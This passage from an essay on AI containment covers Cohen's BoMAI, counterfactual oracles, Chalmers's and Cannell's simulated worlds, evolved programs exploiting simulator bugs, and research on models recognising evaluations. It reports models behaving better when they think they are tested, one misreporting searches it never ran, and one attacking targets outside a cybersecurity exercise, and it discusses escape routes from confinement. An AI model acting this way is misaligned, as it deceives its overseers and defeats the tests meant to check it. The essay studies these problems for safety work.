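Cohen and colleagues saw a gap in this argument. An agent has to learn how its world works, and it might learn the wrong explanation of where rewards come from. One model predicts the reward that the operator gives, while another predicts the number stored in the computer's memory, which someone could alter after the door opens. As long as nobody has altered the number, both models fit the agent's experience equally well. An agent that planned with the second model might try to trick the operator into changing the number later.

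The proposed remedy is to favour models that need little memory to predict what happens during an episode. A model that keeps track of the outside world during the episode should need more memory than one that tracks only the room. If a model needs *ℓ* cells of memory, the agent multiplies that model's initial weight by *β^ℓ*, where *β* is between 0 and 1. Ten extra cells make a model 1,024 times less likely at the outset if *β* = ½, and ten billion times less likely if *β* = 0.1.

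A model is "benign" if the rewards it predicts for an episode don't depend on outside events that the agent's actions in that episode bring about. Write *νᵢ* for the model that the agent considers most probable at the start of episode *i*, and uses for planning. The theorem is

lim P(∃ *i*₀ ∀ *i* > *i*₀ : *νᵢ* is benign) = 1 as *β* → 0.

If the designers make the memory penalty severe enough, they can make it as close to certain as they like that the agent always plans with a benign model after some episode *i*₀. A human mentor chooses the actions in some episodes, though the agent consults the mentor less and less. A second theorem shows that the agent's reward will, in the long run, at least match the mentor's.

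The safety theorem depends on the assumption that every sufficiently accurate model that isn't benign needs more memory than the true one. In support, Cohen and colleagues point out that among the better programs on a public leaderboard of learning tasks, those for larger environments used more memory. This is fairly weak evidence for a claim about every possible model of the world. Cohen and colleagues also assume that no information leaves the closed room and that nobody tampers with the computer.

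"Asymptotically" means that the guarantee applies only in the long run. The theorem puts no upper limit on *i*₀, which could be the tenth episode or the ten-billionth, and gives the operator no way to tell whether it has passed. For any particular *β*, there is also some probability that the agent never settles on benign models. A harsher penalty reduces that probability but also puts the true model at a greater disadvantage against cruder models that use less memory, so the agent may take longer to find the true model.

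For the early episodes, Cohen and colleagues offer only an informal argument. The agent should quickly learn that opening the door ends its rewards, and it should learn this well before it knows enough about the outside world to make elaborate plans there. This is plausible for an agent that starts out ignorant, but less so for one that has already learned from human writing. Nobody could test this on BoMAI itself, because running it would require simulating the whole world along with many alternatives. *Intelligence and Unambitiousness Using Algorithmic Information Theory* (2021), a later version of the work, still describes the design as impractical.

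### Ability, motive and usefulness

Safe questions and short lists reduce an AI's ability to influence the outside world. The counting bound on that influence holds whatever the AI's goals are, but it weakens with every bit of output. The counterfactual oracle and BoMAI leave much of the AI's ability in place and are meant to remove its reason to use it. This argument from incentives holds for answers of any length, but fails if the AI has a goal its designers didn't intend. In Chalmers's terms, these designs rely on an internal constraint, and BoMAI's sealed room helps only because of the agent's goals.

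BoMAI could still do harm by accident, because it is rewarded for proposals that convince the operator, so their correctness depends on how well the operator can judge them. If it designed a pump wheel, for example, it would have no incentive to cause or prevent a crack in the wheel's ninth year. Cohen and colleagues consider such failures tolerable because people can learn from them. In the next episode, a team could ask for the best argument that the last proposal will fail, which would help them judge later proposals. Learning from a failure requires that people survive it and eventually notice it.

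Each restriction also rules out some uses. The counterfactual oracle can answer only questions that a machine can score. Asking it whether a treatment works is pointless unless someone tests the treatment whenever the answer stays hidden. BoMAI must receive its reward before the door opens, so nobody can reward it for a drug that later cures patients.

The inequality that limits the harm a narrow output can do also limits its usefulness. Choosing among *m* messages can raise the chance of a good result by at most a factor of *m* over a random message. Twenty yes-or-no answers are enough to give any six-digit combination for a safe, or to pick the best of a million compounds that chemists have already listed. They can't convey the drawing of a new pump wheel, and a one-bit oracle could only choose between two wheels that engineers had already drawn. People can partly avoid this tradeoff by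 choosing a list that leaves out most of the dangerous options and keeps valuable ones. But they have to know the options in advance, and much of the appeal of a superintelligence is that it might think of something they hadn't.

In 2026 developers mostly build AI for wide output, selling agents that write and run programs, use the internet and work on a single task for hours. An oracle that gave one yes-or-no answer an hour would take more than 20,000 years to send the 180 million lines of proofs that Claude wrote for open-source libraries, even at one bit a line. The counting bound places no useful limit on an agent with such wide output. Its incentives also differ from BoMAI's. *AI Safety* (2026) contrasts the Scientist AI with current frontier models because the Scientist AI's training doesn't reward predictions for their effects after deployment. An agent with no goals beyond the end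 of a conversation would be a poor choice for a project whose success shows only months later.

*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* proposes recovering some of this usefulness by putting any agency into separate code that people can audit and having the predictor decide what that code may do. The combined system can act in the world, so its safety depends on the predictor recognising harmful actions as well as lacking motives.

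For some tasks, a wide output need not reach people. If they write down the statement they want proved and a proof checker verifies the proof, they only have to see whether it passed, which is one bit however long the proof is. Claude's patches to the libraries do reach people, because they change code that people will run. Nobody has a comparable checker for a business plan or a cancer treatment, so people would still have to read the AI's reasoning and decide whether to believe it.

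## Building AI inside a simulated world

Chalmers's own proposal restricts an AI's surroundings instead of its answers. In a simulated world an AI may move, build, argue and invent as it likes, because everything it handles exists only in a computer. He thought this was better than building robots that share our physical environment, since robots may compete with people for space and energy and can physically hurt them. Designers could reduce both risks by making robots weak and undemanding, but he thought it made more sense to look for a way to avoid sharing the environment at all.

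A simulated world still uses real resources, because the computers that run it need land and electricity. But their owners decide how much the AI gets, and an AI that seeks more energy from inside can only obtain simulated sources, such as coal. The simulation prevents only direct physical harm, because anyone who reads about events in it can still carry their effects into our world, as the engineer did with the pump.

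The biggest advantage is probably for research. Keepers can save a simulated AI's state, run copies of it through a famine, a war and a long peace, then return to the saved state and change one detail, which nobody can do with a robot. *The AGI Containment Problem* similarly recommends that testers using any container should be able to add measuring instruments, rerun the AI on the same inputs and get the same result. All randomness must then come from a starting number that the testers set and can reuse. Chalmers wanted keepers to examine the AI's internal processing as well as its behaviour, though how much they could conclude would depend partly on whether the AI had recognised the simulation.

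Developers' most capable systems in 2026 are programs that read, write and operate other computers, so the choice is rarely between a robot and a simulated world. These programs can already change a great deal outside themselves without a body, which makes the safety case for confining them to a simulated world at least as strong as the case for choosing one over a robot. Confinement costs developers more now, though, because they give up a product that people already pay for.

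### Red pills, input and the order of the barriers

The maxim "no red pills" applies to the laws of the simulated world, which should allow no action that leads outside it. "Minimise input" applies to the world's design as well as to what the keepers say, so the world should have as few quirks as possible that hint at a designer. Chalmers imagined an "unintelligent design" movement among the inhabitants, which would search the world for evidence of its creators' weaknesses. "Go slow" applies to the whole process, so that keepers can study each generation of AI before they allow the next.

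The maxim to build AI from human minds conflicts with the maxim to minimise its input. Chalmers's first choice was human-based AI, made for example by copying a brain in software, because the copies would share our basic values. But a copied human already knows a great deal about people and very likely knows what a computer is, so there is little input left to minimise. Chalmers largely avoided the conflict by recommending protective measures for the early stages of non-human AI. The conflict returns with language models, which are not copies of anyone but are trained on what people wrote.

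If the keepers decide that the inhabitants would be helpful and want them to become more intelligent, they can begin to remove barriers. Chalmers would first allow limited communication. Later the keepers would connect the inhabitants to bodies or machines in our world and give them access to their own code. He tentatively suggested that the keepers might have to make this decision once the inhabitants begin to design systems as intelligent as themselves.

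The experiments on persuasion suggest that communication is a bigger step than its place at the start of the sequence implies. Even if the keepers restore an AI to a state in which it had never heard of them, they can't undo what it has told them. A prudent first step would be much narrower than conversation, such as a few yes-or-no answers, for which the counting bound is still a useful limit.

### Minds inside the physics and minds beside it

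Chalmers described two ways to build such a world. The designers could create *embedded* minds by simulating physics in so much detail that the minds arise from it, as ours arise from brains. Or they could create *separate* minds by simulating a simple physics for bodies and landscapes and running each mind as its own program, which receives what the body perceives and sends back what the body should do. Virtual worlds often work this second way already.

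| | Embedded minds | Separate minds |
|---|---|---|
| What the host computer runs | The physics, which includes the minds | One process for the world and others for the minds |
| Computing needed | Enormous | Much less |
| What an inhabitant finds in its head | A brain | Nothing that explains its thoughts |
| How it could study or alter its own mind | With instruments from its own world | Only by a route that the designers provide |
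| How keepers could examine its mind | By picking it out from the simulated matter | By opening one program's memory, which they may not understand |

Simulating the physics of a brain and leaving thought to emerge from it generally takes much more computation than running the thinking directly. A human brain contains about 10²⁶ atoms. Chemists who simulate molecules atom by atom typically recalculate the positions about every 10⁻¹⁵ seconds, so simulating one second of thought this way would take at least 10²⁶ × 10¹⁵ = 10⁴¹ calculations. Simulating whole neurons instead of atoms would take far fewer. Jake Cannell (2022), in *Learning Other's Values or Empowerment in simulation sandboxes is all you need*, put the useful work of a brain at perhaps 10¹⁶ operations a second, which about ten graphics processors of the time could do.

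The host computer also limits how far the inhabitants can improve themselves. In a world simulated down to the last particle, a computer takes no more work to simulate than the sand it was made from, and the inhabitants can keep building until they run out of matter. A more efficient simulator would approximate the inside of a rock but simulate a computer in full, so every new computer would add to the load. Suppose the host is already at full capacity, and the inhabitants double the amount of computing in their world every year. If their first year takes one of ours, the next takes two and the one after that takes four. Their first ten years take 1,023 of ours, so an intelligence explosion in their world might look extremely slow to us.

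Chalmers thought this limit might be useful, since keepers could examine early systems without worrying about an intelligence explosion. A commenter on *Blog post review*, a discussion of Cannell's proposal on the forum LessWrong, argued that the limit might not hold, because an AI that programs much better than people has a good chance of getting far more intelligence out of the same computing power. The commenter preferred to deliberately limit how fast a model can learn.

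A separate mind has more trouble doing this, because it can't access its own program. Chalmers had imagined its situation twenty years earlier in *How Cartesian Dualism Might Have Been True* (1990), which describes simulated beings who evolve, become rational and begin to do science. They find regularities in their surroundings, call them laws of physics, and suppose that the same laws govern their own behaviour. Then they look inside their heads and find an empty box. Their thoughts run on a computer in another universe, under laws they can't observe, so they conclude that they have non-material minds. This is the dualism of Descartes, who held that mind and matter are different kinds of thing.

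Dualism would be more or less true for these beings. In his 2012 reply to commentators, Chalmers called it "process dualism", because one sort of process governs the world and a distinct sort governs the minds in it. He agreed with the philosopher Richard Brown that this holds whether or not the beings are conscious.

The inhabitants' ignorance of their own mechanism is useful to the keepers, because an inhabitant who can't find its mechanism can't improve it unless the designers give it a way to monitor and reprogram itself. The barrier between an AI and its own code is one of the last that Chalmers would lift, and separate minds have it from the start without extra work. The inhabitants could still build computers in their own world and design AI to run on them, but then they would face the disadvantages of an embedded mind. The drawback of separate minds is that an empty head is a very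 large quirk in a world that is supposed to have as few quirks as possible.

### Whether intelligence needs a real environment

Heylighen holds that intelligence depends on a body and rich interaction with the world. If so, an AI developed inside a computer might never become intelligent. Similarly, the neuroscientist Susan Greenfield feared that AI would lack understanding, and the psychiatrist Chris Nunn feared that it would lack culture. Chalmers answered that if bodies and culture are crucial to intelligence, designers can supply them. They could put the AI in a robot among other intelligent systems, or simulate its physical and cultural surroundings along with its brain. He conceded that this might take more computing, and allowed an extra century for it in a deliberately cautious estimate.

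Heylighen had also suggested that a lack of values might slow an intelligence explosion until it levelled off. Chalmers replied that Heylighen's only reason for expecting this lack was that values need rich surroundings, so the worry doesn't apply to an AI with rich surroundings.

Neither man described the approach that developers took, which was to train language models on text that people had already written. These models turned out not to need a body to persuade people or prove theorems. They didn't need Chalmers's simulated society either, because existing text was a much easier source of culture to use.

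Heylighen's view is stronger for skills that involve moving through space. Google DeepMind builds simulated environments partly so that AI agents can practise in them. According to The Decoder, it calls such environments a "key stepping stone" towards AI as general as human intelligence, because they give agents an unlimited supply of worlds to train in. If this is right, interaction matters but can be simulated, which partly supports both sides.

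Chalmers's reply to Heylighen relies on a rich environment, but the richer the environment is, the harder it is for designers to minimise input. A simulated society that started with nothing would have to develop its own language and science, which took people many thousands of years. Copying ours is quick, but everything copied tells the inhabitants something about us.

### A simulator's errors are its inhabitants' physics

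Every simulator departs somewhere from the physics its makers intended. The makers call these departures bugs, but the inhabitants have nothing to compare them with, so to them a bug is part of how the world works.

*The AGI Containment Problem* illustrates this with an AI as capable as a very clever person, trained to get high scores in the video game Super Mario Brothers. The AI would start by running and jumping, then explore everything else the game allows. The game's bugs would be as much a part of its world as electricity is of ours. Human players have already used such bugs to skip levels and to run their own programs inside the game, which lets them set the score to the largest number that fits in its memory, 2³¹ − 1, or about 2.1 billion.

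The AI might then look beyond the game. If the software that reports its score has room for larger numbers, a higher score may be possible outside the game, and further flaws might let the AI run code on the host computer. There it could discover that people and the internet exist, and that other copies of the game have low scores. It could do all this by pursuing a higher score, without setting out to escape or seeing the boundary that its developers see.

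Researchers have seen milder versions of this for decades. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (2018) collects cases from experiments in which programs or simulated creatures reproduce with random changes and a computer selects the most successful. In 1994 Karl Sims used this method to evolve swimmers made of connected blocks. His simulator calculated motion with Euler's method, which assumes everything moves at a constant rate during each small time step. Some creatures evolved to twitch small body parts so quickly that this assumption caused errors, which drove them through the water at impossible speeds.

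A weight on a frictionless spring shows where the energy comes from. Let *x* be its distance from the resting point, *v* its velocity, *h* the length of a time step, and ω a number that is larger the faster the weight swings. Euler's method calculates

new *x* = *x* + *h* · *v*

new *v* = *v* − *h* · ω² · *x*

The energy of the weight is proportional to *v*² + ω²*x*² and in reality stays constant. Substituting the new values shows that each simulated step multiplies it by 1 + (ω*h*)². With steps of a hundredth of a second, a weight that takes 6.3 seconds to swing back and forth (ω = 1) gains about 1% in energy every second, which an experimenter might overlook. If the weight swings ten times as fast, its energy grows by a factor of 2.7 every second.

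A physicist living among Sims's swimmers would have taken the simulator's error for a law of nature that quick movements create energy, and in her world that law would have been true. In a later experiment with soft robots, the physics depended on body size. The simulator used longer time steps for creatures with fewer cells, so some lineages shrank to a few cells. These creatures sank slightly into the floor between steps, and the force of the simulator pushing them out moved them along.

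Inventions that rely on mistakes in a simulation's physics fail outside it. In 1997 the researcher Feldt evolved software to brake aircraft as they land on a carrier, and almost at once got nearly perfect results. The software applied a force so large that it overflowed the simulator's memory and was recorded as zero, but that force would have killed a real pilot. If the inhabitants of a simulated world offered us a cure or a machine, we would have to check that it didn't depend on a similar mistake.

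For containment, the most important errors are those that reach the host. In a 1997 student competition at the University of Texas, programs played five-in-a-row on an unlimited board. One evolved player learned to open with a move extremely far away. Its opponents' programs expanded their model of the board to include the move, ran out of memory, crashed and lost. Nobody had designed a way for a move to affect an opponent's memory, and the rules didn't include one, but this move still affected the programs outside the board.

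Keepers can't expect to find every such connection by studying a world's design. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* also describes an evolved player of the 1980s arcade game Q\*bert that found a bug the game's original developers didn't know about, and so raised the record for such programs from about 24,000 points to nearly a million. But a simulated world can be full of free energy and still have no way out, so it doesn't have to be accurate to be closed. "No red pills" is therefore a claim about the software that runs the world, and keepers could try to prove it the way Claude proved libraries free of crashes, without correcting the physics.

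### Simulated worlds as training grounds

Google DeepMind's Genie models are neural networks that generate a world on a screen as somebody moves through it. In Google's *Ask a Techspert*, a Genie researcher explains that the model simulates everything itself, without a game engine. If you bump into a ball, it rolls because the network has learned that balls roll. The Decoder reported that Genie 3 could keep a world going for only a few minutes, restricted what agents could do in it, and couldn't reliably simulate several agents at once. In October, *Genie 4* (Hadsell, Rivas and Qi, 2026) announced a successor with sound, more advanced physics and more natural human movement. Google's Gemini models help to steer the new model.

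These worlds have odd physics. *Google's Genie 4 creates worlds you can walk through* (Popular AI, 2026) describes a visitor who turns a corner in a castle and comes back to find an extra tower. Google acknowledges that objects and details can drift. An agent developed in such a world would have good reason to believe that objects can appear or disappear when nobody is looking.

Nobody wrote the laws of a Genie world, so keepers cannot inspect them for red pills. But a generated world may be easier to secure than a conventional game, because the network does much the same arithmetic whatever happens in the world, which leaves less software to check. Keepers cannot minimise input about our world, however, because a network trained on recordings of it will reproduce our buildings, tools and faces.

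Google DeepMind's *SIMA 2* (2025) introduced an agent for such worlds. The agent runs outside the world it moves through, so it is a separate mind in the sense above. Its predecessor followed instructions, while SIMA 2 is meant to be a companion that reasons and learns as it plays. But SIMA 2 is built on Gemini, a family of language models trained on human text, including text about neural networks. It is therefore unlikely to conclude that its mind is non-physical when it finds no brain in its simulated head.

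Cannell estimated that GPT-3, a 2020 language model, went through text equivalent to about 5,000 years of human experience in a few months of training. Developers have reversed Chalmers's order. They first give a model information about people and put it to work for the public, and they use simulated worlds mostly for practice, if at all.

Practising in a simulated world does prevent accidents. An agent learning to carry plates in a simulated kitchen can't break real ones or fall on anyone. This use of simulation keeps Chalmers's argument about physical harm but drops the rest of his plan. Agents train in the simulated world and are free to leave it.

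### Cannell's simbox

Cannell's proposal is the most detailed attempt to restore the ideal. His "simbox", short for simulation sandbox, is a simulated world for testing whether an AI design produces minds that are both intelligent and altruistic. The simplest could be a text adventure run by a language model, and later ones might resemble Minecraft or eventually *The Matrix*. The agents would be born, grow up and die inside, and they would need to cooperate and compete to survive.

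They would also have no words for computation or simulation. Cannell thought that nobody should try to confine an AI that is somewhat more capable than a human, knows it is in a simulation and has read much of the internet. Without that knowledge, he argued, even a very powerful mind poses almost no risk of escape. An Einstein-level genius raised in a village around 400 BCE would probably have become a farmer, or at best might have become a philosopher like Plato.

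Keepers would still want to see how inventive such agents are, so magic would replace technology. A well-designed system of magic is a hard puzzle that offers rewards for solving it, and it can include equivalents of nuclear weapons or of raising the dead. In one of Cannell's scenarios, the agent that wins supreme power has to choose between keeping it, with everyone else dead, and giving up its own life to bring them all back.

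Human judges would score the agents' conduct and could inspect their thoughts. Because the agents would never receive the scores, the scores couldn't train them to please the judges. The counterfactual oracle removes an incentive in much the same way. Very little information would leave the simulated world. If an agent's risks outweighed its benefits, the keepers would take out a few bits at most.

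Cannell considered religion a greater difficulty than escape. Agents who believe that a god will judge them after death have a selfish reason to behave well, which would spoil a test of altruism. People have repeatedly arrived at such beliefs. He therefore wanted world designers to write religions and philosophies without a divine judge, or with one who cares about something unrelated to kindness. Confucianism encouraged him because it shows little interest in an afterlife.

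Cannell hoped that all this would require little more than one extra training run. He expected human-level AI to be modelled on the brain, and doubted that transformers, the type of network behind today's language models, would get there in their current form. His estimate no longer holds, because developers now rely on text and using a simbox would mean training a comparable mind without it. On Cannell's figures, a cluster of a thousand graphics processors could run up to a thousand agents in real time, or faster, if they shared most of their memories. In real time, the agents would need five years to live through the 5,000 years of experience that GPT-3 absorbed from text in months.

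The agents would also know more about people than about computers. A simbox might keep them from imagining a computer, but human writers, with help from language models, would create their world, its stories and its gods. Fiction reveals a lot about human psychology, so the agents could learn a good deal about the sort of mind that made them.

### What keepers owe the inhabitants

Chalmers's remark that switching off a simulation could be genocide applies only if its inhabitants are conscious. Some philosophers think consciousness is essentially biological, in which case no simulated being is conscious. Functionalists think any system with the right organisation is conscious, whatever it is made of. Chalmers leans towards functionalism, but he stressed that there is no "consciousness meter" to test a particular system, so a simulation's keepers would have to act without knowing whether its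 inhabitants are conscious.

The greatest scientific advantage of a simulated world is that researchers can run copies of a mind through events such as a famine or a war. This is also its most troubling feature if the inhabitants may be conscious, because researchers would be creating beings to starve and fight. Cannell suggested that designers might avoid pain or fake it to some extent. He also thought that, for now, the danger from selfish AI should outweigh duties to simulated minds.

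Long, Sebo and Sims (2025), in *Is there a tension between AI safety and AI welfare?*, argue that there is a moderately strong one. Safety measures such as constraint, deception, surveillance and alteration would raise serious ethical questions if used on people. Long, Sebo and Sims want researchers to look first for measures that serve both safety and welfare, and to prepare for cases where none exists.

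Chalmers's maxims involve at least three of those four measures. Confinement is a constraint, observation is surveillance, and minimising input keeps the inhabitants from learning where they are. The charge of deception may be weaker than it looks. Chalmers argues in *Taking the simulation hypothesis seriously* that people in a perfect simulation would still have mostly true beliefs, and that their lives could be roughly as good as lives outside. On this view, an inhabitant who believes there is a tree in front of her is right, even if the tree is made of computation. But if Cannell couldn't keep the idea of a cosmic judgement out of a world, he would give the inhabitants a false account of it, which is hard to call anything but deception.

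Slowing the clock, which Chalmers proposed as an alternative to switching off, serves both aims. At a thousandth of normal speed, the inhabitants live through about five weeks during one of our centuries. The world needs roughly a thousandth of the computing power, and the keepers gain time to work on other systems in other worlds. The inhabitants notice nothing, because their thoughts slow down along with everything else. If their minds run separately from the simulated world, the keepers have to slow both together, because slowing only the minds would make the sun seem to race across the sky.

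Cannell proposed stopping the simulated world and storing on disk every agent that matters morally, then reviving them when people can afford to. He estimated that storing a mind would cost about $100 a year at 2022 prices. At that price, a project that tested a thousand designs in societies of a hundred would have to pay $10 million a year to store all 100,000 minds. Cannell expected that running a mind would one day cost only about $10 a year in electricity.

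Pausing a simulated world protects people outside it as well as switching it off does, provided that nobody can restart it without permission. A pause does the inhabitants no harm they could notice if the world is later restarted, but if it never is, the pause is no different from death. Their survival therefore depends on a promise to restart the world, which the operators' successors would have to keep, perhaps long after the project had lost its funding.

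## What behaviour in a simulated world can show

Keepers watch the inhabitants of a simulated world in order to decide how much access to give them. Watching improves that decision only if behaviour inside the simulated world predicts behaviour outside it. The reasoning goes like this:

1. The AI behaved well in the simulated world.
2. It would behave in our world as it behaved in the simulated one.
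3. So it would behave well in our world.

Premise 2 can fail because the two worlds differ. If an AI is honest with neighbours it depends on for food, the keepers still don't know how it would treat people it doesn't need. The premise can also fail when the worlds match closely, if the AI behaves well because it knows someone is watching.

How much a good result is worth depends on how easily a dangerous AI could produce it. Suppose the keepers think a new AI is as likely to be dangerous as benign, and that a benign AI always passes their test. If *q* is the chance that a dangerous AI would also pass, then

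chance that an AI that passes is benign = 1 / (1 + *q*).

If one dangerous AI in ten would pass, this comes to 91%. If nine in ten would pass, it is 53%, and if all of them would, it is 50%, where the keepers started. Ten independent tests, each of which nine in ten dangerous AIs would pass, would raise the figure to 74%, but an AI that passes one test because it recognises it will probably recognise the others too.

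### Forecasts from replayed conversations

OpenAI has checked premise 2 for ordinary chatbots. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) took real conversations with an older model, removed the names, cut each one off after a user's message and had a new model write the next answer. They counted how often 20 kinds of misbehaviour appeared in the answers, then counted again in real use after the new model's release.

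Across three releases, the predicted and actual rates had a correlation of 0.91 on a logarithmic scale, and most predictions were within a factor of two to five of the actual rate. When the rate of a misbehaviour changed by at least half, the replays usually predicted the direction correctly. For the kinds of misbehaviour where the two methods could be compared, the replays were right 92% of the time, while OpenAI's older method, which uses prompts chosen because they had caused trouble before, was right 54% of the time.

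The forecasts for GPT-5.4, the last of the three models, were weaker, and overall no better than assuming that nothing would change from the previous model. The worst forecast was of how often the model would use the web browser as a calculator while acting as though it had run a search. The replays predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 answers, and the real figure was 35.2. Williams and colleagues traced most of their largest errors to differences between the simulated and real environments, which is the first way premise 2 can fail.

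They also warned that simulations can miss rare events. If a catastrophic failure occurs once in ten million conversations, a simulation of one million has only about a 10% chance of containing it. An AI's attempt to escape might be rarer still, and might depend on an opportunity that no earlier conversation offered.

### Keeping information from leaking in

The replays predict well because they copy our world closely. Chalmers recommended the opposite, arguing that a leakproof world must stop information from leaking in as well as out. An AI++ that knew about its keepers could use that knowledge to win its release. Such knowledge also spoils a test, because the AI then knows what its examiners hope to see.

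Chalmers conceded that the AI will unavoidably get some information about us, because we design the world it perceives. A world built to test altruism, for example, will probably contain more opportunities for it than chance would produce, and a clever AI might wonder why.

*UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (2026), from the UK's AI Security Institute, states the opposing requirement that simulated scenarios be realistic enough for an AI's behaviour in them to indicate what it would do in similar real situations. Keepers therefore have to balance how well a simulation predicts real behaviour against how much it reveals about us. A bare world of coloured blocks reveals little, but good behaviour there predicts little about behaviour in a bank or a laboratory. Behaviour in a faithful copy of a bank predicts more, but the copy reveals a great deal about us.

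### What a mind could infer from half a megabyte

Yudkowsky's short story *That Alien Message* (2008) imagines how much an intelligent mind could learn from a small leak of information. It takes place on an Earth where the average IQ is 140 and one person in a thousand is a potential Einstein. One night the stars begin to change, one every second. Each becomes either 256 times brighter or dimmer, so each change carries one bit. The changes stop after about seven weeks, when they have carried 4,194,304 bits, or half a megabyte.

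People notice that the message roughly repeats itself every 32 bits and every 16,384 bits. This suggests a grid of 256 rows and 512 columns, with 32 bits in each cell. Neighbouring cells tend to be similar, like neighbouring points in a picture. After ten years of work two theories remain: the grid is either a picture of objects in a five-dimensional space or the starting state of a computation that follows simple rules. To make sure they aren't just fitting theories to the data, researchers show bright students only the first 32 rows and check how well the students' theories predict the other 224.

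Then a second grid arrives. Its first 128 bits fit small movements of the objects in the picture and look nothing like what the leading versions of the rival theory predicted. The grids are frames of a film, and one arrives every ten years. The third shows how the movements accelerate, and the fifth looks almost exactly as people expect.

The senders turn out to be rather slow-witted, and the humans become fairly sure that their universe is a simulation on a computer in the senders' world. The humans decide not to look for bugs in it, in case they accidentally shut themselves down. They pretend to be stupid, study the senders' psychology, persuade them to grant internet access and then build machines in the senders' world. This takes three of the senders' days from the start of the conversation, or half a billion years for the humans.

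Yudkowsky wrote the story to answer people who say there is a limit to what anyone can deduce from a given amount of data. He agrees, since a mind can't expect one bit to rule out more than half of the remaining possibilities. But twenty well-chosen bits could single out one theory from a million, and the first grid has over four million bits. He thinks a superintelligence watching a falling apple through a webcam would have general relativity among its hypotheses by the third frame.

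The story assumes that the humans live through half a billion years in three of the senders' days. That makes them about 60 billion times faster than the senders, who have no time to notice what is going on. Real keepers can remove this advantage by slowing the simulation or pausing it while they read the logs. But slowing it doesn't reduce how much the inhabitants can think about each piece of information, because that depends on how much computing the keepers let them do before the next piece arrives.

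The story also assumes that the inhabitants are more intelligent than their makers and can stick to one secret plan for hundreds of millions of years. These assumptions may be reasonable for an AI++, but not for the first human-level AI. The humans in the story also receive a direct picture of the outside world, in which they eventually watch the senders trying to teach them the word for "rock". Yudkowsky grants that a bit with no connection to a fact gives no information about it. Without such a picture, inhabitants would have to work out their keepers' psychology from the design of their world alone, which would be much harder.

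The story is a thought experiment, so it isn't evidence that any real system could do this. But it is a good reason not to assume that a small leak is harmless. For today's language models the leak is very large, because they learn from human writing, including papers on how to test AI.

### How often language models recognise a test

*Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (Needham, Edkins and colleagues, 2025) was the first systematic measurement of how well models can tell tests from ordinary use. The researchers gave nine leading models 1,000 transcripts of both kinds, from 61 sources, and asked which were which. The score is the chance that a model rates a random test transcript as more test-like than a random real one, so guessing gives 0.5 and perfect sorting gives 1. The best model scored 0.83 overall and 0.95 on transcripts of AI agents at work. People who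 tried the same task did better overall, scoring 0.92.

Newer models are better at recognising tests. Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) tried 12 models on 746 transcripts in *EvalDetectBench* and found scores from 0.76 to 0.89. Among the models from each of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, the newest scored highest. *Evaluation Awareness Scales Predictably in Open-Weights Large Language Models* (2025) found that larger models recognise tests better than smaller ones.

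The top score of 0.89 can't be compared directly with the human score of 0.92, because the transcripts were different and Li and colleagues picked the questions that worked best for each model. They also found that 11% of the variation in the models' verdicts on real conversations came from which AI had written the replies, a factor unrelated to whether the conversation was a test.

Williams and colleagues found a much sharper contrast when they asked GPT-5.2 to classify its own transcripts. It labelled at least 98.9% of the transcripts from each group of traditional tests as tests, but only 5.4% of those from real conversations. If a model made the same judgements as it worked, and misbehaved only when it thought it wasn't being tested, it would misbehave in about 1% of the tests and 95% of real conversations. The replayed conversations largely avoided this problem, because GPT-5.2 labelled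 them as tests at a rate much closer to that for real conversations.

These scores come from asking a model directly, and a model that can recognise a test when asked may not think about it otherwise. Developers therefore also search the reasoning that models write before they answer for mentions of being tested. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety report released with the model in September, includes tests by the evaluation company Apollo Research. In 41.1% of samples from Apollo's six test environments, Astra's reasoning mentioned that it was in a test. The rate was 27.7% for the earlier GPT-5.5 at the same level of effort, and 50.6% for Astra at its maximum effort. Apollo concluded that the low rates of misbehaviour it saw were not substantial evidence for or against the model's alignment.

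What a model writes can also understate what it has recognised. Donnelly, Chapple and colleagues (2026), in *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness*, cite a comparison that the AI Security Institute made between two versions of Anthropic's Claude:

| Model | Recognised the test when asked afterwards | Mentioned it without prompting |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 12.5% | 11.0% |
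| Claude Opus 4.6 | 45.5% | 2.3% |

Anthropic reported in June 2026 that its model Mythos 5 showed significant test awareness and didn't always put it into words. The second column alone therefore isn't enough to conclude that the newer model was less aware of tests.

Keepers might be able to detect unspoken awareness of a test by looking inside the AI. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) found an internal difference between test prompts and ordinary ones in all six models it examined. But this difference doesn't establish that a model took a particular prompt for a test.

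Donnelly and colleagues looked directly for a model's judgement that it was being tested. They trained a model to add a certain symbol to its answer whenever it recognised a test, without discussing tests in its reasoning. They then tried three families of methods for predicting the symbol from the model's internal state before it appeared, and none did so reliably. They consider this an easy case, so people containing an AI can't yet count on such methods to detect when it has recognised a test.

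### What changes when a model recognises a test

Premise 2 would still hold if models recognised tests but behaved the same. Donnelly and colleagues report mixed evidence on whether they do. Abdelnabi and Salem altered models' internal signs of test awareness and changed how safely the models behaved, but the size and even the direction of the change varied from model to model. Schoen and colleagues added or removed remarks about tests in a model's reasoning, which changed how often it acted covertly. Knecht and colleagues made similar edits to open-weight reasoning models and found small effects at most.

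OpenAI checked whether test awareness could explain why Astra seemed safer than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. In replays of 54,218 coding tasks from OpenAI employees, an automated monitor flagged seriously misaligned actions 34 times for Astra and 73 times for Sol, or 53% fewer for Astra. Astra's reasoning showed test awareness in 9.6% of the tasks, compared with 2.8% for Sol. When OpenAI excluded every task where either model showed such awareness, Astra still had 57% fewer flagged actions. So the awareness the models expressed doesn't explain the improvement, though awareness they didn't express might.

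A model's suspicion that it is in a simulation can also make its bad behaviour harder to interpret. The AI Security Institute gave Astra difficult cybersecurity exercises on a simulated internet. Astra attacked targets outside the exercise in 60 of 499 runs when the instructions didn't mention internet access, and in 2 of 500 when they ruled it out more explicitly. In its reasoning, Astra often considered that the environment might be simulated, sometimes correctly. If it attacks only when it correctly believes the targets are simulated, these results are weaker evidence of what it would do to real ones. But models can get this wrong, and some from other companies have mistaken real systems for simulated ones.

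*UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* argues that if the tasks in a test are the same as those in real use, any suspicion the tasks themselves arouse should arise about equally in both. Behaviour in the test is then still a fair sample of real behaviour. Suspicion makes the test less representative when it arises in only one setting.

### Good behaviour as insurance

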